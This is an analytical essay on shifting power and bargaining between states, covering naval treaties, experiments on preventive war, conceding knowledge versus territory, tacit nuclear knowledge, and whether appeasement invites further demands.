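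Chadefaux's main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none", and Japan was expanding its fleet quickly. The American economy had overtaken Britain's, so Britain could expect to fall behind. Some officials compared Anglo-American relations to those between Britain and Germany before 1914. The United States called a conference, and five powers (the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy) agreed to limit their navies. By his count, the agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 still under construction.

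The treaty shows that a rising state may give up real military strength that it could afford to keep. It is weaker evidence that such a deal prevented a war, because Britain and the United States might have stayed at peace anyway. Chadefaux also argues that states adjust their power to reassure others more often than the visible deals suggest, because a government that expects a hostile reaction may never build the fleet. This is plausible but hard to test, because such restraint leaves few traces.

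Scrapping ships does not stop a shift in power if the underlying economy continues to grow. Chadefaux cites the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, as an arrangement that dealt with this economic source of power. France, West Germany and their partners placed coal and steel, which any large war effort then required, under a common High Authority. West Germany's economy could still grow, and its neighbours would have early warning if it turned its industry to rearmament. The High Authority could impose fines but had no force of its own to collect them, so the arrangement worked mainly by making any rearmament visible.

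### Where these bargains fail

Proposition 2 assumes that the goods states enjoy are separate from the goods that give them power. A power-shifting good such as territory is both, so a rising state has to give up something it values to reassure its rival. In Chadefaux's example, China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to calm its neighbours.

His Proposition 3 covers the extreme case, in which the same good provides both the benefits and the power. As the last section mentioned, war is then possible if the rising state is less patient than the declining one. A simple example has two rounds and a cost of war of 0.1 for each side:

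- State A holds 82.5 per cent of the territory and would win a war now with probability 0.6. It gives the second round as much weight as the first.
- State B holds the rest and cares only about the first round. A war is worth 0.3 to it, so it demands at least 30 per cent of the territory immediately.
- If A agreed and kept 70 per cent, its chance of winning in the second round would fall to 10 per cent.

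After that concession, A could get only 0.2 in the second round (its 10 per cent chance of winning plus the 0.1 that B would give up to avoid a war). A fights because its total over both rounds would be 0.9, while an immediate war is worth 1.1. If B were as patient as A, they could settle. Suppose A keeps 75 per cent and this gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning in the second round. A would then get 1.15 over the two rounds. B would get 0.85, compared with 0.7 from war.

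Chadefaux speculates that autocrats may be more patient than democratic leaders, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. He does not test this, and any effect of patience would be hard to separate from other differences between the two kinds of government.

A third state can also prevent a deal, because if B disarms to reassure C, it becomes weaker against A too. In Chadefaux's three-state model, this extra loss can be so large that B prefers a war with C, even though B and C could bargain over their capabilities. The problem grows with the number of B's other rivals. Chadefaux leaves out alliances, which might help B, and presents the model as an illustration rather than a general result about three states. The Washington treaty may have eased this problem by including five naval powers, since no signatory had to disarm while the other four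 built freely.

Capabilities can also be hard to divide. A country's first nuclear weapon may change its position far more than any small addition to its conventional forces. The rising state may then be able to offer only a concession too small to satisfy its rival or one so large that it would then fear for its own safety. This is the same kind of jump as in the river example, and Proposition 2 excludes it by assuming that capabilities are finely divisible and that the odds change smoothly. Whether a transfer of AI capability would cause such a jump is still conjecture.

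Leaders may also be punished at home for making a deal. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, accepted the London naval agreement of 1930, a follow-up to the Washington treaty. Many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded this as treason, and an attacker tried to assassinate him the same year. A leader who reaches a deal also cannot guarantee that a successor will honour it.

Powell shows that a struggle for power inside one state can cause a war even if the state as a whole would gain from peace. Suppose two states are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. State 1 as a whole should accept any share above 40 per cent, and state 2 should be willing to offer as much as 60 per cent. But suppose the faction ruling state 1 takes everything for itself while in office, and has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office after a peaceful settlement and a 90 per cent chance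 after a victory. It would then need 72 per cent of the prize to prefer peace, which is more than state 2 will offer. The rival faction would be willing to promise the rulers a share of the benefits of peace, but it cannot commit to handing that share over once it takes office.

### Laboratory tests

Unlike historians, experimenters can simulate a crisis and rerun it with a smaller shift in power, using volunteers and small sums of money. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had students in Nanjing play a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player part of a pie worth 10 tokens, and the declining player accepted or fought. The winner of a fight took all 20 tokens from both stages, and each player paid 5 tokens for fighting. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance in the second.

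War in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens to the declining player (80 per cent of 20, less 5). The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage. It could also promise tokens from the second stage, but by then the declining player would be too weak to enforce the promise. In theory, the declining player should always have fought. The experimenters then changed one feature of the game at a time.

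| Version of the game | Value of war to the declining player | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 56.6 per cent |
| First-stage chance of winning cut to 70 per cent | 9 | Peace | 41.0 per cent |
| Rising player's second-stage offer is binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3 per cent |
| Two minutes of free messages before each round | 11 | War | 28.9 per cent |
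| Same partner and roles for all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37.4 per cent |
| Cost of fighting raised to 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8 per cent |
| Cost of fighting cut to 1 | 15 | War | 71.8 per cent |

Across the first three versions, players fought less when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself, as the theory predicts. But the theory predicts a change from certain war to certain peace, and the rate of fighting fell by only 12 to 16 percentage points. Caution may be part of the explanation, since many declining players in the basic game accepted a safe 10 tokens instead of gambling for an average of 11. Some players also rejected offers that seemed unfair, even when accepting would have earned them more tokens.

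Binding offers helped less than they could have because rising players often offered too little. In 42 per cent of cases, their total offer was below the 11 tokens that a war was worth. Declining players fought about 60 per cent of the time after these low offers, compared with about 32 per cent after offers of 11 or more.

In the basic game, the rising player also announced a non-binding plan for the second stage. As the theory predicts, this had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought. Surprisingly, free conversation roughly halved the rate of war, although it was no more binding. The messages seem to have helped players agree to split the total equally, with the declining player getting either all 10 tokens in the first stage or 5 in each stage. Classmates playing for about ten dollars may trust such an agreement more easily than governments would.

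In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested how a longer expected future affects bargaining. One player repeatedly proposed how to divide a resource, and the other could accept or trigger a costly lottery for all of it. Both knew that their relative strength would change and how likely the game was to continue after each period. When continuation was more likely, bargaining broke down more often, particularly after the players had gained experience. In many other experiments, a longer future encourages cooperation because players can punish cheating, but in Tingley's game it gives the declining player more periods at a disadvantage.

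This result need not conflict with the one for fixed partners in the table, where repeated play reduced fighting, because the two experiments repeated different things. Abbink and colleagues restored the original odds at the start of every round, so partners could build a reputation without either becoming permanently weaker. In Tingley's experiment, a longer game meant more bargaining after the change in strength, so his result is closer to the theoretical claim that patience can make war more likely.

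In both experiments, the odds shift regardless of what the players agree, so the results bear more directly on preventive war than on power-shifting goods. Abbink and colleagues suggest letting the first-stage bargain determine the later odds. They expect this to produce more fighting, although a generous concession to the declining player could also reduce its fear. Fearon's model implies that players who could transfer power one token at a time should fight less than players who had to transfer it in a single block.

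## How does conceding knowledge differ from conceding territory?

In Fearon's territorial model, two states divide a fixed amount of land, so whatever one gains the other loses. By contrast, a state that teaches a rival how to build a jet engine still knows how to build one, but the rival becomes more likely to win a war.

Knowledge also differs from land in whether the giver can take it back, how finely the giver can divide it, who can see the transfer, and whether the receiver can pass it on. Because the giver keeps a copy, it loses less by conceding knowledge than by conceding land, but the other differences often make the concession riskier.

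### Two stocks instead of one

Suppose each state has its own stock of strength, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the two stocks combined. A giver with 6 units then has a 75 per cent chance of beating a receiver with 2. If all strength came from a territory of 8 units, this assumption would be the same as the earlier rule p(x) = x. The table compares a gift of land with a gift of knowledge, and adds a third state that starts with 6 units.

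| | Giver's strength | Receiver's strength | Giver's chance against the receiver | Giver's chance against the third state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gift | 6 | 2 | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Giver cedes 2 units of land | 4 | 4 | 50 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Giver teaches 2 units of knowledge | 6 | 4 | 60 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Receiver then teaches the same 2 units to the third state | 6 | 4 | 60 per cent | 43 per cent |

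After giving away knowledge, the giver can still do everything it could do before, but its chance of winning against the receiver is 15 percentage points lower. Ceding land lowers that chance by 25 points, because the giver itself becomes weaker while the receiver becomes stronger.

A state that shares knowledge keeps a copy, which also protects it against other rivals. In Chadefaux's three-state model, a state may prefer war with one neighbour to disarming, because disarming would also weaken it against the other. Sharing knowledge does not weaken the giver against a third state as long as the receiver keeps the knowledge to itself.

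State 2 keeps a copy of any knowledge it concedes, but this makes only a small difference to bargaining between the two states. In the example of the fifty slices, state 2 would give up one per cent of the territory to delay a war by a round. If state 1 demanded useful knowledge instead of land, state 2 would lose no territory that round, and would accept a shift of about 1.1 percentage points in the odds instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, nine-tenths of what state 2 lost by ceding a slice was later bargaining power, and it still loses that when it concedes knowledge.

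Teaching can at most give the receiver the same knowledge as the giver, whereas a state that keeps ceding territory can end up with no land. But equal knowledge need not mean equal strength. A receiver with twice the giver's workforce might turn the same knowledge into twice the strength, and would then win two wars in three.

### Giving knowledge and giving it up

A rising state can avoid a war by surrendering some of its future strength. Chadefaux observes that resolve, military training, morale, knowledge and experience are "typically impossible to give up or transfer". This seems too strong a claim about transferring knowledge, since states do train one another's officers and engineers. But engineers keep their knowledge even if their government orders them to stop work.

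A state can therefore reassure a rival by sharing knowledge, but not by giving up its own. In the two-year example, A could have prevented B's attack by scrapping some of its own weapons. Teaching B enough to produce the same odds would have worked equally well, while leaving A just as strong against everyone else. But sharing can only bring B's knowledge up to A's level, so if B insisted on a lasting lead, A would have to give up something else.

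Chadefaux thinks this obstacle is less serious than it looks, because knowledge wins wars mainly in combination with material capabilities. Luxembourg, for example, could never rival Russia, despite its technology. He suggests that strength might equal M<sup>a</sup>I<sup>1−a</sup>, where M stands for material capabilities and I for immaterial ones such as knowledge. If a is one half, a state with four times its rival's knowledge can make their strength equal by cutting its material capabilities to a quarter of its rival's. This works as long as the state doesn't rebuild. A state that still knows how to build the ships it scrapped can build them again, so its rival should be less reassured than the current odds of winning a war would suggest.

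Because knowledge cannot be returned, conceding it also rules out a correction that the territorial model allows. Under defence dominance, a state with too much land can hand some back, but a state that had learned too much would have to compensate its rival with land or with knowledge of its own. The giver also cannot take knowledge back if the receiver misuses it. It can stop teaching, or it can grow strong enough to offset what it gave away. In the table, a giver that doubled its strength from 6 to 12 while the receiver stayed at 4 would recover its 75 per cent chance. A giver that doubts it can stay ahead therefore has more reason to refuse at the outset.

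### Slices, secrecy and copies

Fearon's peaceful result requires each concession to be small enough to leave the odds of winning a war almost unchanged. A state can divide what it teaches into very small lessons, which should make knowledge easier than land to concede safely. But even a short lesson can add a lot of strength, because pieces of knowledge often work only in combination. If a weapon depends on ten techniques, the first nine lessons may add almost nothing to the receiver's strength, and the tenth may add nearly all of the gain. The last lesson then resembles the river crossing, and even fully informed states may fight over it.

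Both states in Fearon's model always know the current division. A moved border is much harder to hide than a conversation between engineers, and even the giver may not know how much a visiting delegation learned. Capability may also reach a rival without a deal, through theft, imitation, publication or the movement of people, which is called leakage.

Wolitzky's model of unobserved offers implies that this uncertainty raises the risk of conflict. Secrecy also makes gifts of knowledge less reassuring, because a rival can count scrapped ships but cannot easily check whether a state that claims to have shared everything has held back its best designs.

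A state that passes on knowledge still has it, unlike a state that passes on land. The two-state models leave out the possibility that the recipient will pass the knowledge on to a third state. In the last row of the table, the giver's chance against the third state falls from 50 to 43 per cent even though it gave that state nothing. A giver therefore has to consider how much it would lose if everyone who may eventually learn the knowledge did so, and should concede less if it cannot control who learns it.

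The receiver has some reason not to pass the knowledge on, because it too becomes weaker relative to any state it teaches. In the example, its chance against the third state falls from 40 to 33 per cent. If the two are allies, the drop gives it little reason to hold back.

### Teaching for payment

Economists have studied a similar problem in job training. A firm that teaches a worker a general skill cannot stop the worker from leaving with it. In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) asked how an expert can still profit from training a novice. In the most profitable arrangement, the expert first teaches the novice, for free, just enough to produce 1/e (about 37 per cent) of full output. The novice then gradually earns the rest.

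The prospect of further lessons takes the place of an enforceable contract. An earlier version of *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models this with a novice that starts with no money and may leave at any time with whatever it has learned. The teacher and novice can trade knowledge for cash on the spot, but neither can commit to future payments or lessons. If either breaks the arrangement, all dealings stop.

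In a simple case with two lessons, suppose that a fully trained novice produces $100 a period and that δ = 0.85. The expert first teaches enough for the novice to produce $85, which grows with interest to $100 by the next period. The remaining knowledge would raise the novice's output by $15 in every period, which is also worth $100, so the novice is just willing to pay all its savings for it. The expert would receive a smaller payment if it taught more in the first lesson, because the remaining knowledge would be worth less, or if it taught less, because the novice would have less money.

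The expert does better with more lessons. Under the best plan, training takes seven periods, and the novice's output rises as follows:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice's output | $38 | $44 | $52 | $61 | $72 | $85 | $100 |

The novice's output grows at the interest rate. The novice gives the expert everything it earns until it receives the last lesson, and keeps everything it earns after that. These payments are worth $226 to the expert at the outset, compared with $85 under the two-lesson plan. If the expert had taught everything at once, the novice's output would have been worth $667 in total, which is $189 more than it is worth with the delay.

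Knowledge transfer takes longer when the parties are more patient. At δ = 0.97 the opening gift is still about 37 per cent of full output, but training lasts 34 periods because a patient novice will keep paying for a more distant reward. Patience also slows the transfer in Fearon's model, but it does so because the state losing territory resists harder, whereas the expert holds knowledge back to collect more payments.

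Garicano and Rayo also consider a novice whose knowledge hurts the expert, as when a company trains a future competitor. If each dollar of the novice's output costs the expert 50 cents, the opening gift in the same example falls to $12 and training takes 14 periods. As the loss approaches a dollar, the training time grows without limit. The analysis applies only if the novice gains more than the expert loses, so that teaching still increases their joint output.

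A dispute between two food companies illustrates the model. In 1996 the French company Danone formed a joint venture with Wahaha, a Chinese maker of children's milk drinks that wanted to learn Danone's technology. By 2007 Wahaha could make all the drinks itself, and Danone accused it of selling similar products outside the venture. Danone owned 51 per cent of the venture but lost its court battles in China. In 2009 the companies settled, and Wahaha paid Danone $300 million to keep the intellectual property.

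The case shows that a legal right may be worth little once the other side has learned what it needs. It is not a clean test of the model, because in the model a well-planned relationship never ends in such a quarrel. The companies also fought over who owned a trademark, and a trademark is not knowledge that a novice can learn.

Information can also be hard to sell because the buyer does not know what it is worth. If the seller reveals it to prove its value, the buyer no longer needs to pay. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) model a firm deciding whether to hire an agent who may not be competent for a project. They show when the agent does best to give away some information first and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs". Each disclosure helps persuade the firm while leaving something to sell.

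The agent can capture only part of the information's value in this way, but adding a third party to the model lets the agent capture the maximum. In Garicano and Rayo's model, by contrast, everyone knows what the knowledge is worth, and training is gradual because the novice is short of cash.

### A pupil that can go to war

In these models, a giver's leverage over a receiver comes from what it has not yet taught. A state that hands over everything at once has nothing left to withhold, while one that keeps making discoveries can replenish what it withholds. When Garicano and Rayo let many experts compete for novices, however, training speeds up. In the stable outcome that novices like best, experts teach everything immediately and receive nothing. A state that rations its knowledge would similarly lose its leverage if another state offered to teach the same things faster.

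The model's assumption that the novice is short of cash fits states less well. In the model, the transfer is gradual because the novice cannot pay for all the knowledge at once. In the example above, a novice who started with $667 could buy it all immediately. Many states could pay for what they want to learn, so a shortage of cash would not by itself make the transfer gradual.

The most important difference is that neither model includes the option of war. In both, the worst a novice can do is leave and stop paying the expert. A state can use what it has learned against the state that taught it, and may do so once the teaching ends.

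Suppose that a receiver holds 20 per cent of a disputed territory and has a 25 per cent chance of winning a war. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a war cost of 1, war is worth 1.5 to the receiver and keeping its share for ever is worth 2, so it prefers to keep its share. If lessons from the giver raised its chance of winning to 50 per cent, war would be worth 4. The giver could delay a war by promising more lessons, but would eventually have to cede land or fight. The same would be true of any gift that raised the receiver's chance of winning above 30 per cent.

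In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert always has a reason to begin teaching because it can plan the lessons so that it gains overall. A state that foresees such demands may do better to teach nothing. It might still teach if the receiver was already dissatisfied and the lessons would gain time, or if the knowledge had peaceful uses valuable enough to outweigh the lost leverage. The apprenticeship model would not cover knowledge that only changed each state's odds of winning a war, because any improvement in one state's odds would worsen the other's equally and leave no joint gain.

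### When a blueprint is not enough

All these examples assume that a receiver can use whatever it is told. But much practical skill is tacit, meaning that nobody has put it fully into words and perhaps nobody can. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that such knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons, based on the weapons' history and their designers' recollections. If so, a state that received only documents might gain much less power than their contents suggest.

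The physicists on the first bomb project underestimated this kind of work. They expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, not turning it into a bomb. As the two researchers recounted in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously enough.

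Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which the American laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. The physicists knew nothing about how such weapons worked, but they succeeded, which suggests that secrecy about basic design offers limited protection. They did not have to build the bomb, however, so the experiment does not contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings about development as a whole.

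What a state gains from conceded knowledge also depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning the people, equipment and institutions needed to use that knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a nuclear weapons programme requires: fissile material, physicists and chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A blueprint given to a state with none of these would hardly change the odds of a war or satisfy a state that wanted real power. It could change the odds sharply if it was the only thing the receiver lacked. A giver therefore has to judge the receiver's capacity as well as the value of the document.

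Conceding knowledge is more like conceding land when the knowledge is tacit. An engineer teaching abroad is not working at home, so the giver loses that engineer's work for as long as the lessons last. Other states are more likely to notice a long training programme than a copied file, and the giver can recall its teachers before the pupils are ready. The pupils will also find it harder to pass on a skill than a document. This protection weakens once the pupils can train others, and the record of nuclear assistance, which a later section examines, gives some idea of how strong it is. It may also be weaker for AI, since anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and enough computing power can run the model.

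Tacit knowledge also qualifies the claim that a state cannot give up what it knows. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. A state that later wanted them would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying. Uninvention is a matter of degree, because documents would survive and a capable newcomer can work out a good deal, as the Livermore physicists showed.

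*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) applies similar reasoning to disarmament. It treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of unmaking a weapons complex, along with ending the supply of materials and dismantling the institutions. A state could make its disarmament more credible by letting this knowledge erode. But designers keep much of their skill for years after they stop work, so this would do little to reassure a rival that was deciding whether to attack now.

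## When is it rational to concede, and do concessions invite further demands?

A state that wins one concession may demand another because the concession made it stronger or because it learned that the giver yields under pressure. Only the gain in strength depends on what the giver conceded. A challenger that uses threats to win a fishing right can learn as much about the giver's resolve as one that wins a fortress, but the fishing right does not strengthen its army.

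A concession can invite further demands by making the recipient stronger or by showing that the giver is willing to yield. If the problem is added strength, the giver can offer money or some other good instead. Changing the good does not help if the recipient has learned that the giver will yield, and every other state that was watching may have learned this too. In Fearon's model, both states are fully informed from the start, so neither learns anything from a concession, and demands continue without any loss of reputation.

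Kim and Morrow argue that states should press for change whenever they expect to gain by it, and that others will grant a state's demands as it rises in power. A string of demands is therefore weak evidence that the state facing them has lost its reputation. Powell (1996) models how the distribution of power affects war and relates the risk of war to the gap between what states have and what they could expect to get by force. A concession can change both, and under offence dominance in Fearon's sense it can widen the gap for the challenger.

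### When the challenger's aims are unknown

A government often does not know how much would satisfy its challenger. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models Britain's position in the 1930s this way. A declining state faces a rising one whose aims may be limited or unlimited, and would rather fight than concede only if those aims are unlimited. Because it is growing weaker, it would rather fight any war early. Standing firm early lets it fight from a better position but raises the risk of an unnecessary war. In equilibrium, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

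In a simple example, the declining state holds goods worth 100, and the challenger asks for a piece worth 20. A war now is worth 50 to the declining state. If it concedes and the challenger stops there, it keeps 80. If the challenger comes back for everything, the declining state has to fight from a weaker position, and that war is worth only 30. Conceding is better if the chance that the challenger will stop is above 40 per cent.

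If the piece is a fortress whose loss would reduce the value of a later war to 10, that chance has to be above 57 per cent. If neither the concession nor the delay affected the odds of winning, a later war would still be worth 50, and the state could find out what the challenger wanted without weakening its military position. Finding this out by conceding a power-shifting good leaves the state weaker in any later war.

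Fearon describes a 1995 model by Powell in which one state decides when to stop making demands and the other decides when to stop conceding and fight. Fearon notes that the model fixes the pace of demands and concessions in advance. It can therefore explain when a state stops conceding and fights, but not how much it should offer at each step.

A state may also concede without hoping that the challenger will stop. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) distinguish three purposes of concessions: resolving grievances, reducing a secondary threat so that the state can concentrate on a greater one, and gaining time to rearm or find allies. They argue that Britain was mainly buying time to rearm against Germany and that its leaders understood the Nazi threat.

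If a state delays a conflict by making a concession that shifts power to its rival, it must gain more strength than the rival during the delay to recover its original position. Suppose that two states each have 6 units of strength, and one cedes land worth 1 unit to the other. The balance is now 5 to 7, so the state that ceded the land must add 2 more units than its rival during the delay to restore even odds.

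### When other challengers are watching

The usual case against conceding rests on reputation. The formal version began with a puzzle about a chain store that faces possible competitors in several towns and threatens each with a price war. If everyone knows the store would lose money by fighting, it has no reason to fight in the last town, where there are no later competitors to deter. Its threat in the second-to-last town is therefore not credible either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty can make the threat credible. If competitors think there is some chance that the store enjoys fighting, an ordinary store can gain by fighting early and being mistaken for one that does, whereas giving way would reveal that it is ordinary.

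Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, adds the assumption that fighting uses up resources. A central state faces two challengers in turn. Each either concedes t, which might be a tax or respect for a territorial claim, or refuses. The state can let a refusal pass or fight, which costs each side k. A strong state recovers t by fighting and a weak one recovers nothing. The challengers know only that the state is strong with probability π. A strong state that has already fought once recovers only t/a from a second fight, where a measures how much the first fight drained it.

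If t = 15, k = 10, π = 0.8 and a = 2, a strong state gains 5 by fighting the first challenger. A second fight would cost 10 and recover only 7.5, so the state would not fight again. The second challenger knows this and refuses to pay.

If the state lets the first challenge pass, it loses 15 but keeps its full strength. The second challenger now has an 80 per cent chance of meeting a state that would fight and make it lose 25 in all. Its expected loss from a challenge is therefore 20, so it prefers to give up 15. The strong state thus earns 15 by conceding and 5 by fighting. A weak state can also concede, and since both types do, the second challenger can't infer the state's type from the concession.

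The table shows the values of t for which each policy can deter the second challenger, with k = 10 and π = 0.8 as before.

| Effect of the first fight | Readiness to fight the first challenger can deter the second | Conceding to the first challenger can deter the second |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of strength (a = 1) | 10 to 40 | Only at exactly 10 |
| Some loss (a = 1.25) | 12.5 to 22.2 | 10 to 25 |
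| Heavy loss (a = 2) | Never | 10 to 40 |

The figures in the last column depend on the odd belief that any state which fights the first challenger must be weak. Treisman also checks the more natural belief, that a state which fights is strong, and describes the difference as small. It makes no difference in the last row, but in the middle row the range for conceding shrinks from 10–25 to 10–12.5. The case for conceding is therefore solid when one war would badly drain a state, but much weaker when the state has the resources to fight several.

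Treisman also lets the central state choose how much to demand. It can then obtain less from a challenger that has less to lose from fighting, so even a state determined to look tough should ask less of its more warlike neighbours. A state that may face a more warlike challenger later also has a reason to save its strength now. Even a strong state would concede when it would lose a great deal by fighting, so doing so shows little about how it would behave when it would lose little. Conceding to a nuclear power, for example, should not suggest a lack of resolve against a non-nuclear one.

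His main example is Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900. Britain agreed to arbitration over Venezuela's border, conceded an American right to build a Central American canal, and accepted most of the American position on the Alaskan border. At its height, the Boer War tied down 300,000 British troops in South Africa. France did not conclude from Britain's retreat over Venezuela that Britain was soft, or at least did not act on that conclusion. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

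Spain under Philip IV took the opposite course and fought on several fronts to protect its prestige. A campaign in Italy helped cut funding for its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman offers the two cases as illustrations. They can hardly test his model, because it often allows both policies under the same conditions, and he accepts that one could rationalise most behaviour in a similar way.

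In this model, fighting drains the central state but conceding does not, and the good that the state concedes strengthens nobody. These assumptions fit a disputed border in Guiana better than a naval base. If, in the worked example, the concession itself halved what the state could recover from a later fight, a state that had conceded would no longer deter the second challenger. Conceding would then earn nothing, while fighting would still earn 5. A state with many rivals has good reason to avoid wars over minor goods, but the argument does not extend to goods that its deterrent depends on.

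### When a small demand is a test

A threat to fight over something minor is usually hard to believe. Gurantz and Hirsch (2017), in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, show that it can be credible if the disputed object has some military value and the defender fears what the challenger may do next. Under certain conditions, a very minor transgression can serve as a test of the challenger's intentions, even when the defender initially thinks the challenger is unlikely to be aggressive.

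In a simple example, peace is worth 100 to the defender, or 95 if it tolerates the transgression. A war now is worth 60. A war after the transgression would be worth only 40, because the challenger would have gained a military advantage. The defender initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the challenger plans to attack later. Tolerating the transgression is therefore worth 89.5 on average, far more than the 60 from fighting now.

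But suppose the defender has threatened war. A challenger that wants only the minor object has little reason to risk war for it, whereas one that plans to attack later still wants the advantage it would bring. If the challenger takes the object anyway, the defender should become much more suspicious. Once the defender puts the chance of a later attack above about 64 per cent, it prefers to fight now. The challenger can foresee this, so the threat may stop a challenger with limited aims from taking the object.

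If the object gave no military advantage, a later war would still be worth 60 to the defender, so the defender would have no reason to fight early, however suspicious it became. The defender's threat to fight is credible because the object shifts power, not because the defender wants to impress onlookers, and the defender is better off for being afraid.

Levine and Ohanian (2024) reach a more favourable view of waiting in their working paper *When to Appease and When to Punish*. They model a challenger who may follow a small attack with a larger one. Some challengers are committed to the small attack whatever the defender does, but try to stop afterwards. Others launch it only as a step towards the larger prize. The defender announces in advance which attacks it will punish, and suffers a loss if it abandons this commitment.

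If half the committed challengers manage to stop after the small attack, a defender that punishes only the larger attack has to carry out its threat half as often. That threat is also enough to deter the opportunists. In this equilibrium, a strong defender, one known to be bound to its word, appeases the challenger by letting the small attack pass. In another equilibrium, a weak defender would abandon its commitment, so a strong one punishes the small attack to distinguish itself. The weak defender does nothing and suffers the larger attack.

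The small attack does not make the challenger harder to punish later. If it did, waiting would no longer be attractive. In the example where half the committed challengers stop, waiting saves nothing once the first gain has doubled what the punisher loses by punishing.

Levine and Ohanian call a challenger sincere if it stops after the first attack and hard if it continues. They count Turkey as sincere because it made no larger attack in the 49 years after it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Putin as hard because Russia invaded Ukraine after taking Crimea. Because these labels depend on what happened afterwards, they would not have helped a government that had to decide how to respond to the first attack.

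### Do leaders judge an opponent by its past retreats?

If reputation works as the models suggest, government records from crises should show leaders discussing their opponent's earlier retreats. Press looked for such reasoning in German decisions during the crises of the 1930s. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. They did not judge the threats by whether the Allies had kept earlier commitments. He reached a similar conclusion about American leaders in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba.

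Jonathan Mercer argued in the 1990s, drawing on psychological research, that adversaries rarely acquire a reputation for weakness. Leaders tend to attribute an opponent's backing down to circumstances, but its standing firm to character. A state could then earn a reputation for toughness but would seldom lose it by conceding.

These findings give a state little reassurance about ceding a good that shifts power. If leaders judge threats by the military balance, a concession that shifts the balance toward the recipient makes the giver's next threat less believable, regardless of the giver's reputation.

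Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo offer another possible explanation for why past retreats don't come up in discussions during a crisis. They argue that observers learn from a retreat how much a state cares about an issue. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already included this in their view of the state's interests, and they concentrate on new information such as troop movements. The effect of a retreat should therefore appear earlier, in the decision to start a dispute.

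Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister inferred from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain made deals over colonial questions and would not use force. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would miss this reasoning. Britain did fight, so a reputation can affect what a challenger does even when it is a poor guide to what the defender will do.

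### What the statistics show

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), which they later defended in War on the Rocks. Their dataset covers 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether one began a dispute with the other. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and let the effect fade to zero over ten years.

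| Comparison | Likelihood of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not having yielded for ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the state had recently been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the challenger to which it had yielded | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded in a territorial dispute last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
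| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

The link between yielding and later challenges also held in comparisons of each pair of states only with itself at other times. A change of leader did not remove the effect. Yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller and statistically insignificant association with new territorial challenges.

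The fifteenfold figure looks like strong evidence that territorial concessions invite more demands, but it does not show why. The two explanations are hardest to separate in territorial cases, because land can strengthen the state that receives it. A state that has just yielded in a territorial dispute is also likely to have a neighbour with unresolved claims, unlike many of the states it is compared with. The researchers controlled for national capabilities with an index of population, economic and military resources, but such an index would hardly change if a state lost a fortified ridge. Their data on how disputes ended also do not record whether what a state conceded shifted power.

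The result for onlookers is better evidence of reputation, because they did not receive what was conceded. But a state that has ceded a fortress is weaker against everyone, so an onlooker might challenge it without concluding anything about its resolve. A cleaner test would include only concessions that left the military balance unchanged.

States also choose when to concede, which can create a misleading association between conceding and being challenged later. Suppose 100 vulnerable states each have a 20 per cent chance of being challenged next year, 100 secure states each have a 5 per cent chance, and nothing they do affects these chances. If 80 of the vulnerable states but only 20 of the secure ones concede in a dispute this year, challengers will target about 17 per cent of the states that conceded and 8 per cent of those that resisted. Conceding would appear to double the risk even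 though it has no effect.

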